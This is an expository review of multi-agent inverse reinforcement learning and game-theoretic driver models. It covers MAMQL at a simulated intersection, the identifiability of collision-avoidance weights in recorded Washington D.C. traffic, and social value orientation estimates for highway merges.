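At the intersection, the demonstrators had an average return of 1.72 and the cars trained with MAMQL had 1.71. Haynam and colleagues compared MAMQL with four other methods: behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions directly; independent IQ-Learn, which applies the single-agent method to each car separately; multi-agent IQ-Learn, which extends it to several cars; and MA-AIRL.

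It isn't clear whether these returns are totals for all the cars or averages per car. The paper's formula adds up the rewards of all the cars, so four cars that arrive safely would score 8 before discounting. If the reported figures are averages, the maximum is 2. The table shows the crashes each reading implies, assuming no discounting and that every car either arrives or crashes.

| Method | Average return | Share of cars that crash, if the return is per car | Cars that crash per run, if the return is a sum over four |
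|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 1.72 | 4.7% | 1.05 |
| MAMQL | 1.71 | 4.8% | 1.05 |
| Multi-agent IQ-Learn | 0.31 | 28% | 1.28 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.14 | 36% | 1.36 |
| Independent IQ-Learn | −1.14 | 52% | 1.52 |
| MA-AIRL | −1.62 | 60% | 1.60 |

If the return is a sum, more than a quarter of the demonstrators' trips end in a crash. Each crash involves two cars, so that means about one crash in every two runs, which would be strange for experts. If the return is per car, there is about one crash in every 11 runs.

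The per-car reading seems more likely. In Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env*, the standard version of the intersection averages the controlled cars' rewards. But Haynam and colleagues changed some of the standard settings, which give 1 point for arriving and −5 for a collision, so the code can't confirm this reading.

Discounting could also explain part of the shortfall. With γ at 0.99, a car that arrives in 15 steps without crashing has a discounted return of 1.72. If the return is instead summed over the four cars, each would need about 150 steps to bring the crash-free total of 8 down to 1.72, which is a lot for a scene that lasts 13 seconds in the standard simulator.

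MAMQL did well on either reading. It nearly matched the demonstrators, and on the per-car reading the gap of 0.01 amounts to one additional crash for every 600 cars. Behavioural cloning, independent IQ-Learn and MA-AIRL all did worse than four cars that never moved, which would score 0 as long as nobody hit them. MAMQL's lead is real, but the competition was weak because these methods had hardly learned the task.

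### What trained programs can prove

Simulated demonstrators make it easier to learn a reward. They learned to drive by maximizing one, so the assumption that they roughly do so is true by construction. The researchers also know the discount factor. Unless discounting accounts for the whole shortfall, the demonstrators sometimes crash, so the data show what happened just before a collision and how often the demonstrators risked one. Recordings of ordinary human driving almost never show either.

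How the demonstrators learned to drive also affects which rewards there are to infer. Farama Foundation's *The Multi-Agent setting* describes a standard recipe in which one program controls all the cars and learns from each car's observations, using the same reward for every car. This would make the game fully cooperative, because a car would gain nothing for itself by going first. Haynam and colleagues don't say that they used this recipe, and their remark that the cars compete for the right of way suggests that each car had its own reward. If they did use a shared reward, there would be much less conflict in the experiment than their description implies.

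Four copies of one program may also develop a convention during training, such as cars on one road always going before cars on the other, and the learned rewards could wrongly represent it as a preference. Human drivers at the same junction have different habits.

The intersection is still a reasonable first test, because a method that failed to recover a reward from simulated drivers who fit its assumptions would be unlikely to work with people.

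### Did MAMQL recover the reward?

Across the intersection and two other simulated domains, Haynam and colleagues report that MAMQL often improved on earlier multi-agent methods by a factor of more than two to five in average reward, the amount of experience needed for training, and accuracy in recovering the true rewards. For the intersection, though, they give only one overall error for the recovered rewards. They don't report separately how close MAMQL came to the 2 for arriving and the −4 for colliding, which they would need to do to support their contrast between the two objectives.

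An overall figure can hide a missing crash penalty. Suppose that in 50 trips of 20 steps each, 48 cars arrive and two crash, roughly the demonstrators' rate on the per-car reading. The true reward is zero on 950 of the 1,000 steps. One learned reward might get arrivals exactly right and ignore crashes, while another does the reverse.

| Learned reward | Average squared error | Correlation with the true reward |
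|---|---|---|
| 2 for arriving, 0 for crashing | 0.032 | 0.92 |
| 0 for arriving, −4 for crashing | 0.192 | 0.39 |

The reward that ignores crashes scores very well on both measures because crashes are rare. A car that maximized it would avoid a collision only if the collision kept it from arriving. The omission becomes harder to notice as the demonstrators get better, and with perfect demonstrators it would not affect either measure.

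An outside re-test gives more reason for doubt. *MA-UITD* (published in October 2026) compares its method with MAMQL and MA-AIRL on three simulated games, none of which involves driving. One of them, Gems, comes from Haynam and colleagues. Two players can each collect gems of their own colour for 1 point, or meet at a purple gem for 6, so they must balance competition and cooperation. Half the demonstrations were cooperative and half were competitive.

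Players trained with MAMQL collected purple gems 51 per cent of the time, almost the same as in the demonstrations, while players trained with MA-AIRL never did. MAMQL's average return was 2.59, against 3.58 for the demonstrators and 0.52 for MA-AIRL. Yet the rewards MAMQL inferred had a correlation of only 0.14 with the true ones, compared with 0.23 for MA-AIRL and 0.71 for the new method. In a second game, where two agents have to spread out over two landmarks, the correlation was −0.14 for MAMQL, 0.64 for MA-AIRL and 0.94 for the new method. MAMQL also imitated the demonstrators least well in that game.

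These figures, each based on three training runs, come from the developers of a competing method, although they tuned all three methods and gave them the same information. A learned reward that differs from the original only by shifts in time, as described earlier, could also correlate poorly with it and still produce the same driving. Yu and colleagues gave their discriminator a separate component to absorb such shifts, which may partly explain why MA-AIRL's rewards did better than its behaviour in Gems.

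Even so, the Gems result makes it hard to treat MAMQL's near-perfect score at the intersection as evidence that it found the right reward. A learner can balance cooperation and competition much as the demonstrators do and still have a poor estimate of what they wanted. The return of 1.71 is good evidence that MAMQL drives well among similar cars. To test the reward itself, researchers could train new cars on it at a differently shaped junction, or among drivers pushier than the demonstrators.

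### Separating the wish to arrive from the wish not to collide

Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, build the distinction between arriving and avoiding collisions into the learning method. In the first stage, their program looks at each agent on its own and learns how it typically moves towards a goal. In the second, it assumes that all the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent minimizes

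shared loss from its interactions with the others + departure from its own typical behaviour

A neural network represents the shared loss, and the program adjusts the network until the equilibrium resembles the demonstrations. The demonstrators were five simulated discs that steered like cars towards separate goals without colliding. After 50 demonstrations, a robot using the learned policy kept a greater distance from the other four agents than one using only the first stage, without losing efficiency. Over 100 trials, the robot with the learned policy performed about as well as the program that had generated the demonstrations.

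This fits the idea that a program can learn about arrival by watching one agent at a time, whereas avoidance requires a model of the interaction. But the first stage doesn't fully separate the two, because it learns from agents who were already avoiding each other. If they usually slow down in the middle because that is where they meet, the program will treat slowing there as part of how they like to travel. Sun and Murphey also evaluate the robot's behaviour by its distance from others and the true cost of its path, but they don't test whether the learned loss matches the true cost of a near miss. And the other agents planned on the assumption that the robot reasoned as they did, which makes them unusually easy to coordinate with.

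A car might instead learn about another road user by interacting with them. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, give the example of a vehicle and a pedestrian at an intersection, who share an interest in safety but have different destinations. Their program is given its own reward and estimates the other agent's reward over repeated interactions. As it updates this estimate, it changes its own behaviour to do better, which changes what it observes next.

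In a simulation of a robot navigating near a person, the robot's total reward was −21.1, close to the −20.2 it got when both sides' rewards were known from the start. A method that assumed the person and the robot wanted the same thing got −54.2, and one that ignored their influence on each other got −101.5. The results suggest that treating the encounter as fully cooperative lowers the robot's reward substantially, though ignoring the interaction lowers it more.

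In one of the other simulated tests, the agents began by acting at random and improved over 50 rounds of interaction. Learning this way would be dangerous for a real car near pedestrians. Mao and colleagues restrict the learned reward's parameters to a fixed range and penalize large ones, so the largest crash penalty the program can infer depends partly on the researchers' choices, as it does with the methods for recorded highway driving.

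Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, combine inferred objectives with a closer reliance on demonstrations. A neural network estimates each agent's cost weights from the agents' past movements and a map. The planner then looks for an equilibrium under those costs, with an added penalty for departing from a reference policy that starts out centred on the demonstrated trajectory. This penalty grows in high-risk situations and shrinks elsewhere. It is a sensible precaution, but it gives the inferred costs less weight when a collision is most likely. A car in such a system could avoid accidents by staying close to what the demonstrators did, even if it had a poor estimate of how much they minded a crash.

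Outside simulation, there is no known reward to compare the inferred one with. *MA-UITD* also infers rewards for five pairs of mice that had to reach the same zone together to be fed. One mouse in each pair tended to lead. The leaders' inferred reward depended mostly on their position, while the followers' increased strongly when they were close to their partner. The only support for this pattern is that it fits the recordings and looks plausible. The problem would have been severely underconstrained without restrictions, so the researchers allowed the reward to depend only on the two animals' positions and the distance between them. They also had little data at the shortest distances, which matter most for cars, and marked off that part of their graph.

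## Recorded drivers at four intersections in Washington, D.C.

Researchers studying recorded traffic have no known reward to check their results against, but they can test whether very different weights fit the recordings equally well. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions*, using a game in which every vehicle has its own weights for speed, smoothness, keeping a gap and avoiding conflicts. They fitted the game to 819 vehicles and tested the weights of 120. The recordings constrained the speed weight for all 120. Of the 55 vehicles that had another vehicle on a conflicting path, 71 per cent could have had almost any conflict weight in the range tested without a noticeably worse fit.

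### Working backwards from paths to costs

A dynamic game is a continuous counterpart of the Markov games in earlier sections. Players steer and accelerate over time, and each tries to minimize their own cost. Solving such a game forwards means computing the players' equilibrium paths from their costs, while solving an inverse dynamic game means inferring the costs from recorded paths.

*Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that estimates the weights and the players' exact paths together, requiring the paths to satisfy the basic conditions of an equilibrium under those weights. The researchers tested it on simulated encounters between two cars, each with weights on reaching its goal, keeping away from the other car, speed, turning and acceleration. From a single noiseless encounter lasting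 25 seconds, the method reliably recovered the relative sizes of all the weights, and its accuracy declined only gradually as the researchers added noise. An avoidance weight can therefore be learned in principle, at least when the drivers behave exactly as the model assumes.

In one example from Peters and colleagues, a car turns left early to avoid another car it will meet later, but the program is given only the first part of the encounter. Peters and colleagues included the unseen remainder in their model and could explain the turn with a modest penalty for being close to the other car. An older method, which assumed the encounter ended at the last observation, needed an extremely large penalty to explain the same turn. How much a driver seems to care about avoiding others therefore depends partly on how far ahead the analyst assumes the driver is looking.

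Researchers have also begun to fit game-theoretic models to real traffic. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, modeled drivers as noisily rational and used recorded trajectories to learn how they weigh safety, efficiency and traffic rules when one turns left across the other's path.

Khakpour and colleagues rely on a more laborious search than Peters and her or his co-authors did in simulation.

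Their program tries a set of weights, computes the equilibrium, and measures how far each simulated vehicle is from the real one at every moment. It then uses the results so far to choose the next set. It adjusts one driver's weights at a time, with 28 trials for each driver, and then goes through all the drivers again.

### One afternoon in Foggy Bottom

The recordings come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Third Generation Simulation Data (TGSIM) Foggy Bottom Trajectories* (2024). Twelve fixed cameras filmed four intersections in the Foggy Bottom neighbourhood between 3 and 5 p.m. on a sunny weekday, and the dataset gives each road user's position every tenth of a second. Khakpour and colleagues extracted 412 short scenes. A typical scene follows one car and up to five other vehicles near its path, from three seconds before the car enters the intersection until two seconds after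 it leaves. They fitted the game to 370 of the scenes and kept the other 42, which contain 96 vehicles, for testing.

Three of the intersections have traffic lights. Only 116 of the 819 vehicles, or 14 per cent, used the one without lights, where drivers must decide among themselves who goes first. The recordings don't show whether a light was red or green, so the researchers gave every model the permissions to move that they could observe in the traffic. These permissions settled much of the order before the game began.

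The dataset also tracks pedestrians and cyclists, but the game includes only vehicles. If a driver slowed down for somebody on a crosswalk, the program had to attribute the slowing to something else, such as a low desired speed. The data also come from one dry afternoon in one neighbourhood, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about drivers in general.

### The cost of going slowly and the cost of getting close

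In simplified form, the speed and conflict terms are

speed cost = w_v × (speed − reference speed)²

conflict cost = w_c × exp(−d² / 2R²)

The reference speed depends on the driver's desired speed, which the program also fits. In the conflict term, d is how far apart the model predicts the two vehicles will be, and R is 3 metres. The exponential equals 1 if the vehicles are heading for the same spot at the same time. It falls to 0.61 when d is 3 metres and 0.01 when d is 9 metres. A large w_v means the driver dislikes departing from the reference speed, and a large w_c means the driver will give up much speed or comfort to avoid a close crossing.

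Other terms penalize leaving the lane, hard acceleration and sharp steering. For a car following another in the same stream, a gap-keeping term uses the Intelligent Driver Model, the standard car-following formula that served as a comparison for DriveIRL. A separate penalty, the contact barrier, rises steeply just before two vehicles touch. The researchers set its size themselves. Each driver also perceives the others with a delay, which had a median fitted value of 1.31 seconds.

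Each vehicle therefore has ten fitted parameters, or seven if no other road user is within 20 metres, because the program then leaves the gap-keeping weight, the conflict weight and the delay at their default values. With these parameters, the simulated vehicles were on average 1.00 metre from the real ones. In SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator with handwritten driving rules, the average distance was 1.46 metres after the same kind of fitting.

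The program was given where each vehicle would end up and when, which makes such a close fit less impressive. Among the 521 vehicles with a partner nearby, the terms for other vehicles (gap-keeping, conflict and contact) reduced the error from 1.03 metres to 0.88. But when Khakpour and colleagues gave new vehicles the average parameters of similar drivers, these terms no longer made a significant difference. Only 58 of the new vehicles had a partner, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

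### Changing one weight at a time

*Identifiability of car-following dynamics* (Wang, Delle Monache and Work, 2021) distinguishes two ways a parameter can be identifiable. It is structurally identifiable if perfect measurements would determine it from almost any starting conditions. It is practically identifiable if a particular set of recordings determines it, given where the vehicles were, what they did and how accurately they were measured.

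Khakpour and colleagues tested for practical identifiability by replacing one fitted parameter of one vehicle with nine values spread over the range allowed in the search. They solved the game again for each value, holding everything else fixed. If the position error did not rise by at least 5 centimetres or 5 per cent, whichever was larger, on either side of the fitted value, they counted the parameter as not identifiable for that vehicle. In a second version of the test, they did not give the program the vehicle's end point, and they also counted how often the error had a clear minimum, with a rise on both sides.

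The table gives results for seven of the ten parameters. The range is the median difference between the largest and smallest error as the parameter varies.

| Parameter | Vehicles | Not identifiable | Range, end point known | Range, end point unknown | Clear minimum, end point unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed weight | 120 | 0% | 1.92 m | 0.96 m | 21% |
| Desired speed | 120 | 37% | 0.29 m | 6.65 m | 32% |
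| Acceleration weight | 120 | 6% | 0.88 m | 0.94 m | 10% |
| Steering weight | 120 | 50% | 0.15 m | 0.12 m | 2% |
| Gap-keeping weight | 28 | 21% | 0.94 m | 1.61 m | 18% |
| Perception delay | 68 | 50% | 0.08 m | 0.28 m | 13% |
| Conflict weight | 55 | 71% | 0.00 m | 0.06 m | 0% |

Changing the speed weight typically moves the simulated car by a metre or two, while changing the conflict weight usually has no measurable effect. This is the most direct evidence so far, from real drivers, for the contrast Haynam and colleagues drew between arriving and cooperating.

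The result for speed is weaker than "identifiable for all 120 vehicles" suggests. With the end point unknown, only 21 per cent of vehicles had a clear best value for the speed weight. For many of the others, the recordings may rule out a very small weight without establishing how large it is. The conflict weight had no clear best value for any vehicle.

Position error might be the wrong measure for a term that matters only briefly, so Khakpour and colleagues also measured how close the vehicles came, the error around the time they were closest, and the time between one vehicle leaving the shared point and the next arriving. Changing the conflict weight affected at least one of these measures for 53 per cent of the vehicles, but only 11 per cent had a clear best value. The recordings therefore contain some information about conflict avoidance, but not enough to estimate its weight for most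 drivers.

This should make us cautious about the fitted values. Vehicles going straight had a median conflict weight of 199 at the intersection without lights, compared with 68 at the lights. It would make sense for drivers to be more careful where no light protects them. But if most values fit equally well, the value the search returns is weak evidence about the driver. The groups at the intersection without lights were also small, with between 3 and 22 interacting vehicles each. The researchers treat these differences as descriptive.

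### Crossings too far apart to be informative

The conflict weight is hard to identify because the recorded drivers kept well apart. In the median crossing, the predicted separation was between 9 and 13 metres, where the conflict term is close to zero. At 13 metres, it is less than 0.01% of its maximum. Even if the weight were a hundred times larger, the cost at 13 metres would be smaller than the cost at 9 metres under the original weight.

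Careful drivers never demonstrate crashes, as earlier sections noted, and these recordings also lack close crossings. The ambiguity about conflict weights is easier to resolve than the one in the two-car game, where some rewards had no effect on the observed equilibrium however long the observer watched. Drivers with different conflict weights would behave differently in a close crossing, so recordings of close crossings could distinguish them. Khakpour and colleagues want to fit the game to such data next.

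The finding also depends on the shape of the conflict term, which the researchers chose. In the simulations by Peters and colleagues, the avoidance term is the negative logarithm of the squared distance between two cars, and it applies at every distance. Its push away from the other car is about 3 times as strong at 3 metres as at 10, while the push from the conflict term in the Washington study is about 47 times as strong. Lian and colleagues measure safety by adding the time until a car reaches the conflict point to the difference between the two cars' arrival times, so an extra second between arrivals counts the same whether the cars arrive one second or ten seconds apart.

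With either of these terms, crossings at 10 metres would affect the fit much more, and the weight might well pass the test. But the analyst would have measured drivers' caution at 10 metres and extended it to 1 metre with a logarithm or a straight line, so the recordings still would not show how drivers feel about a near miss. With the term used in the Washington study, the lack of evidence is at least visible.

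### Following distance and desired speed

The gap-keeping weight was identifiable for 79 per cent of the 28 followers tested, and changing it altered the time between two vehicles passing the same point by a median of 0.95 seconds. Drivers in a queue constantly adjust to the car ahead, so the recordings contain plenty of evidence about how they do it. Gap-keeping is a collision-avoidance term by the definition used here, and it was easier to identify than the desired speed, so avoiding collisions is not always the hard part to learn.

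The Intelligent Driver Model supplies the size of the gap that a driver wants, which is not one of the ten parameters. The weight measures how strongly the driver keeps to that gap. The study therefore shows that recordings can reveal how much a driver cares about a margin once someone has defined it.

The test may also be too lenient, because it varies one parameter at a time. Two parameters can each look well determined even when a change in one can offset a change in the other. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test on four car-following models, including the Intelligent Driver Model. They let all the parameters vary together and searched for the two most different sets of values that produced nearly the same gaps.

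One of the models sets a car's acceleration to

k₁ × (gap − τ × speed) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

where τ is the time gap that the driver wants. Wang and colleagues found a case in which k₁ could be 0.001 or 1 without changing the car's path at all. The simulated driver started at exactly the desired gap, and the value of k₂ happened to keep the car there whatever its leader did. Since the car never strayed from the desired gap, nothing in its path showed how hard the driver would have worked to restore it. The conflict weight in Washington is hidden for much the same reason.

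The Intelligent Driver Model did better. With perfect measurements, the two most different sets of parameters that produced nearly the same gaps had time gaps of 2.79 and 2.90 seconds and standstill distances of 10.6 and 8.4 metres. As Wang and colleagues allowed larger errors, up to a mean squared error of 1 square metre, increasingly different drivers became indistinguishable. Models rarely fit real data more closely than that, and the Washington study's average error of 1 metre is similar. The 79 per cent figure is therefore probably optimistic, although Wang and colleagues varied different parameters, so their results don't show that the gap-keeping weight is unidentifiable.

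Desired speed is the clearest case of an arrival parameter that is hard to learn. When the program was given a vehicle's end point and arrival time, varying the desired speed changed the error by only 0.29 metres, and the parameter was not identifiable for 37 per cent of vehicles. A car that must reach a given place at a given time has to travel at roughly the recorded speed, whatever speed its driver preferred. When the program was not given the end point, varying the desired speed changed the error by 6.65 metres, more than anything else did.

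Some of the fitted desired speeds look odd as preferences. At the traffic lights, right-turning vehicles had a median desired speed of 8.6 metres per second, compared with 7.3 for vehicles going straight, though few people want to drive faster round a corner than along a street. The right-turn figure comes from only 25 vehicles, and desired speed hardly affects the fit, so the figure may partly reflect the model's other terms.

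Treiber and Kesting (2013) give a more extreme example in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*. They fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to recordings from a car in a German city. In one recording, traffic was so congested that the car never cruised freely, so any desired speed above 72 km/h fitted about equally well, and the best fit was about 1,000 km/h.

They conclude that each parameter needs its own driving situation in the data. If that situation is missing, the analyst should set the parameter to a plausible value instead of fitting it. In their example, fixing the desired speed barely changed the other estimates. The time gap, for instance, went from 1.03 to 1.02 seconds.

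On this account, whether the relevant situation occurs in the recordings matters more than the distinction between arriving and avoiding others. I think this is the better way to state the Washington result.

Researchers can still collect the missing data more easily for arriving quickly than for cooperating to avoid collisions, because empty roads are easy to find and drivers try to avoid close crossings.

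### Ninety-three closer encounters

A weight that hardly affects the fit can matter a great deal when a simulated car is in a situation missing from the recordings. Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles on crossing or merging routes and shifted one vehicle in time so that both would reach the shared point within two seconds of each other. This gave 93 encounters, all much tighter than the real ones. Both vehicles planned five seconds ahead and revised their plans every half second. Each had the average parameters of its group, except that both had the same conflict weight.

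| Conflict weight | Encounters with a collision | Median smallest gap | Median peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | −0.15 m | 2.54 m/s² |
| 31.6 | 47% | −0.01 m | 2.60 m/s² |
| 100 | 43% | 0.39 m | 2.51 m/s² |
| 316 | 28% | 0.93 m | 2.29 m/s² |
| 1,000 | 12% | 2.11 m | 1.86 m/s² |

A negative gap means the vehicles overlapped. With the largest weight, the vehicles collided less and braked more gently, because they began to adjust earlier. Collisions became rarer in 10 of the 12 pairs and disappeared in 6.

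For most of the drivers tested, the recordings were not enough to distinguish between weights whose collision rates here differ by a factor of four. An engineer who simply used the fitted values could therefore get a car with either the higher or the lower rate. Even a weight of 100, which lies between the two medians for vehicles going straight, led to a collision in 43 per cent of encounters. Real drivers would surely do better than that, so the fitted game is a poor guide to how people behave when there is little room to cross.

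The remaining 12 per cent of collisions came from the contact barrier, whose penalty had an upper limit. Close to contact, a simulated driver could lower the total penalty by accepting the barrier's penalty instead of braking. The handwritten rewards that penalized a crash less than a delay had the same fault. Khakpour and colleagues replaced the barrier with a rectangular one and made it a hundred times stiffer. These changes, together with a conflict weight of 1,000 and a higher steering weight, removed every collision. No pair of vehicles got stuck waiting for each other, and in the hardest encounter one vehicle braked at its limit of 6 m/s².

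If the 93 encounters were independent, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. They come from only 12 pairs, so the upper limit could be higher. The experiment shows that the new settings are much safer than the old ones, but not that they are safe enough for a road.

The researchers chose the conflict weight and the barrier to meet a safety target and did not learn them from the drivers. Vehicle positions hardly constrained the steering weight either, but for that weight the researchers could also use the sideways acceleration in 490 recorded turns, which had a median peak of 1.59 m/s². A steering weight of 100 gave 1.89 m/s² in simulation, within the usual human range, while the lowest weight gave 4.05 m/s². The researchers had no recordings of people in tight conflicts to compare with the conflict weight, and the goal of avoiding collisions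 doesn't determine a single value. With the stiffer barrier in place, a conflict weight below 1,000 might also have prevented every collision.

The higher conflict and steering weights also made predictions of the real vehicles slightly more accurate, reducing the average error from 7.45 to 7.29 metres when the model was given only the route. This could suggest that real drivers are more cautious than the fitted averages. But both weights changed at once, so the improvement may have come from the steering weight.

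### Selfish, independent and cooperative drivers

In the main version of the game, each driver minimizes their own cost and takes the others' responses into account. Khakpour and colleagues compared it with two variants that have the same cost terms. In the independent variant, drivers react to a fixed forecast of the other vehicles and assume that nobody will react to them. In the cooperative variant, drivers together minimize their total cost, so one will accept a delay if it lowers the others' costs by more than it raises that driver's own. The researchers fitted each variant separately and also tested SUMO and the maximum-entropy IRL method that Wu and colleagues had used on roundabout drivers.

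The researchers used each model to predict vehicles' positions from their starting positions, speeds and routes. For each prediction, they estimated the model's parameters only from other scenes. The table gives the average position error in metres for the 819 vehicles.

| Model | With a partner nearby (521) | Without a partner (298) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested game | 7.62 | 7.16 | 7.45 |
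| Independent drivers | 8.09 | 7.23 | 7.78 |
| Cooperative drivers | 8.04 | 7.31 | 7.77 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 8.55 | 8.10 | 8.38 |
| SUMO | 10.68 | 11.72 | 11.06 |

All these errors are far larger than the 1 metre error in fitting. On the 96 test vehicles, the game's error was 7.42 metres, and about 90 per cent of the squared error lay along the vehicle's path. The model mostly predicted a car's path correctly but got its timing wrong, partly because it lacked the signal phases.

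The self-interested game did best. It beat the independent drivers by 0.47 metres for vehicles with a partner but by only 0.07 metres for the rest, as we would expect if real drivers anticipate one another's reactions. It beat the cooperative drivers by 0.42 metres with a partner and 0.15 metres without. Drivers have little to cooperate about when nobody is near, so part of the 0.42 metres probably has some other cause.

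Khakpour and colleagues conclude that drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own objectives. The data support this modestly, since the differences between the models are statistically clear but amount to only about 5 per cent of the error, and they almost disappear in other settings. When fitted to the data, the three versions had errors of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 metres. When the models were given each test vehicle's final position but not its arrival time, the cooperative version had a slightly smaller error than the self-interested one (4.09 metres against 4.33), but the difference was not significant. The comparison also covers only complete selfishness and complete cooperation. Drivers who give some weight to other people's interests would fall between the two, and the next section discusses models of such drivers.

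The IRL method learned a single reward for all drivers, whereas the game used averages for six groups, defined by the presence of traffic lights and the direction of travel. This difference explains little of the game's lead of 0.93 metres, because using groups instead of a single average improved the game by only 0.13 metres. The IRL method may have been hurt more by its assumption that other vehicles would hold their initial speeds. Among 90 pairs of test vehicles, it brought four or five pairs within 2 metres of each other, centre to centre, depending on the information it was given about their destinations. The game brought at most one pair that close, and the real drivers never came that close.

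None of the versions contains a rule about who goes first. The game can have several equilibria with different passing orders, and the solver's starting point helps determine which one it finds. The solver starts from a plan in which everyone drives at their desired speed and ignores the others. When the model was given the end points, it reproduced the real order in 7 of 8 test pairs in which one vehicle waited for a gap. This is encouraging, but eight pairs is a small sample, and the end points partly reveal the order.

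### Who moves first

An encounter between drivers can be described as a Nash game, in which they choose at the same moment, or as a leader-follower game, in which one driver commits to a move and the other responds. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of both in six datasets of recorded traffic from highways, city streets, intersections and roundabouts.

The researchers collected 11,879 encounters in which two vehicles were about to need the same piece of road and at least one clearly changed its speed. They estimated how fast each vehicle would have gone on its route without the other, and looked for the moment when its actual speed began to differ from that estimate by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds. They classed an encounter as concurrent if these moments were within 0.4 seconds of each other for the two vehicles, and as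 sequential otherwise.

Depending on the dataset and the type of encounter, between 34 and 59 per cent of encounters were concurrent and between 34 and 55 per cent were sequential. In at most 13 per cent, only one vehicle changed its speed. The proportions also varied between places for the same type of encounter. When paths crossed at German roundabouts, 53 per cent of encounters were sequential and 34 per cent concurrent, while in the nuPlan recordings the figures were almost exactly reversed. The order in which the vehicles moved was stable in 80 to 100 per cent of sequential encounters, which suits a leader-follower model. Li and colleagues conclude that traffic contains a "mixture of interaction structures" and that no single game describes all of it.

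A vehicle that moves second isn't necessarily responding to the first, so Li and colleagues also checked whether a vehicle made a new change after the other had begun to change. It did in about 41 per cent of the cases they could assess, and in the rest it had already started changing before the other did. This percentage excludes vehicles that showed no response at all, so it doesn't measure how often drivers ignore each other.

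The timing is also hard to interpret because about 64 per cent of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, the interval that defines a concurrent encounter. Some moves that look simultaneous may therefore be quick reactions. But 0.4 seconds is short compared with the median delay of 1.31 seconds in the Washington study, so some moves that look like reactions may come from two drivers anticipating each other or responding to the same traffic light. Li and colleagues acknowledge that timing alone doesn't establish what the drivers wanted, what they knew or whether they were in equilibrium.

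This uncertainty mainly affects what an analyst can infer about the reward for avoiding collisions. The choice of game doesn't change a lone driver's wish to arrive. But when two drivers meet, the analyst has to decide what each knew about the other's move, and the answer may differ between encounters.

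## Highway merges: estimating how much drivers care about one another

At the Washington intersections, a game between self-interested drivers predicted real drivers' movements slightly better than a game between fully cooperative ones. Most people are probably somewhere in between. Highway merges are a good place to study this, because a driver who sees a car coming down the on-ramp can often choose between braking to let it in and holding speed, making it wait. Several research groups have tried to express that choice as a number for how much one driver cares about another. With such a number, a designer could set a car's cooperativeness as directly as its desired speed.

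### An angle from selfish to altruistic

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, took their number from psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) describes how a person divides rewards between themselves and someone else, and psychologists often express it as an angle φ. In a game between two drivers, each driver maximizes

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

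At 0° drivers count only their own reward, at 45° they count both equally, and at 90° they count only the other driver's. A driver at −45° is competitive and counts the other driver's loss as a gain. In the laboratory studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial (near 45°) and about 40 per cent are individualistic (near 0°).

Suppose car A is on the ramp and car B is on the highway. If B brakes, B loses 1 point and A loses nothing. If B holds its speed, B loses nothing, but A loses 3 points because it has to slow down and wait for another gap.

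| B's angle | Utility of braking | Utility of holding speed | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1 | 0 | Hold speed |
| 45° | 0.71 × (−1) = −0.71 | 0.71 × (−3) = −2.12 | Brake |

B switches from holding to braking when φ is about 18°, where tan φ = 1/3. If A lost 6 points by waiting, rather than 3, the switch would come at about 9°. An analyst's inference from B's braking therefore depends on how much the analyst thinks the delay matters to A.

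Schwarting and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to learn the rewards from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US government collection of traffic recordings. To estimate a driver's angle, their program tries many candidate angles, computes the Nash equilibrium for each, and compares the path that equilibrium predicts with the path the driver has taken so far. It assigns higher likelihood to angles whose predicted paths match more closely, and updates the estimate as the merge unfolds.

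In the example, if B is noisily rational with β = 1, B brakes 27 per cent of the time at 0° and 80 per cent at 45°, so seeing B brake once triples the odds that B's angle is 45° rather than 0°. A recorded path contains more information than a single choice, but only while the two cars affect each other. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate settled near that value as the cars competed for the gap, then drifted away after the merge.

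Any errors in the rewards also affect the estimated angle. According to Muench and colleagues, Schwarting and colleagues simplified the reward learning by treating the other cars as obstacles that don't react. Muench and colleagues tested the same simplification on two simulated agents that reacted to each other and whose weights they knew. For one agent, the three inferred weights were about 62, 69 and 78 per cent of the true ones, so their ratios were wrong as well as their overall size. An angle estimated using such rewards may partly compensate for their errors.

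### Ninety-two recorded merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested their model on 92 merges into congested traffic. They compared it with a baseline in which each driver plans alone and treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The table gives the average squared error in predicted position, relative to that baseline.

| Model | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline without interaction | 1.00 |
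| Game, all drivers at 0° | 0.947 |
| Game, best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game, angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The last row shows the 25 per cent reduction in prediction error that the work is known for. Because the errors are squared, the typical error in metres fell by about 13 per cent. The game by itself reduced the error by only 5 per cent. Most of the improvement came from dropping the assumption, made by other game-based planners of the time, that all drivers were selfish and alike.

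The angle may not measure how much drivers care about one another. In one merge, the highway driver first looks egoistic and leaves no room. Three seconds later the driver drops back and looks more prosocial, then closes the gap after the merge and looks egoistic again. A person's regard for strangers probably doesn't change twice in a few seconds, so the angle seems to describe what the driver is doing at each moment. Because the program can keep adjusting the angle, it may also be compensating for errors elsewhere in the model. The angle is still useful to a car that only needs to predict what the driver ahead will do next.

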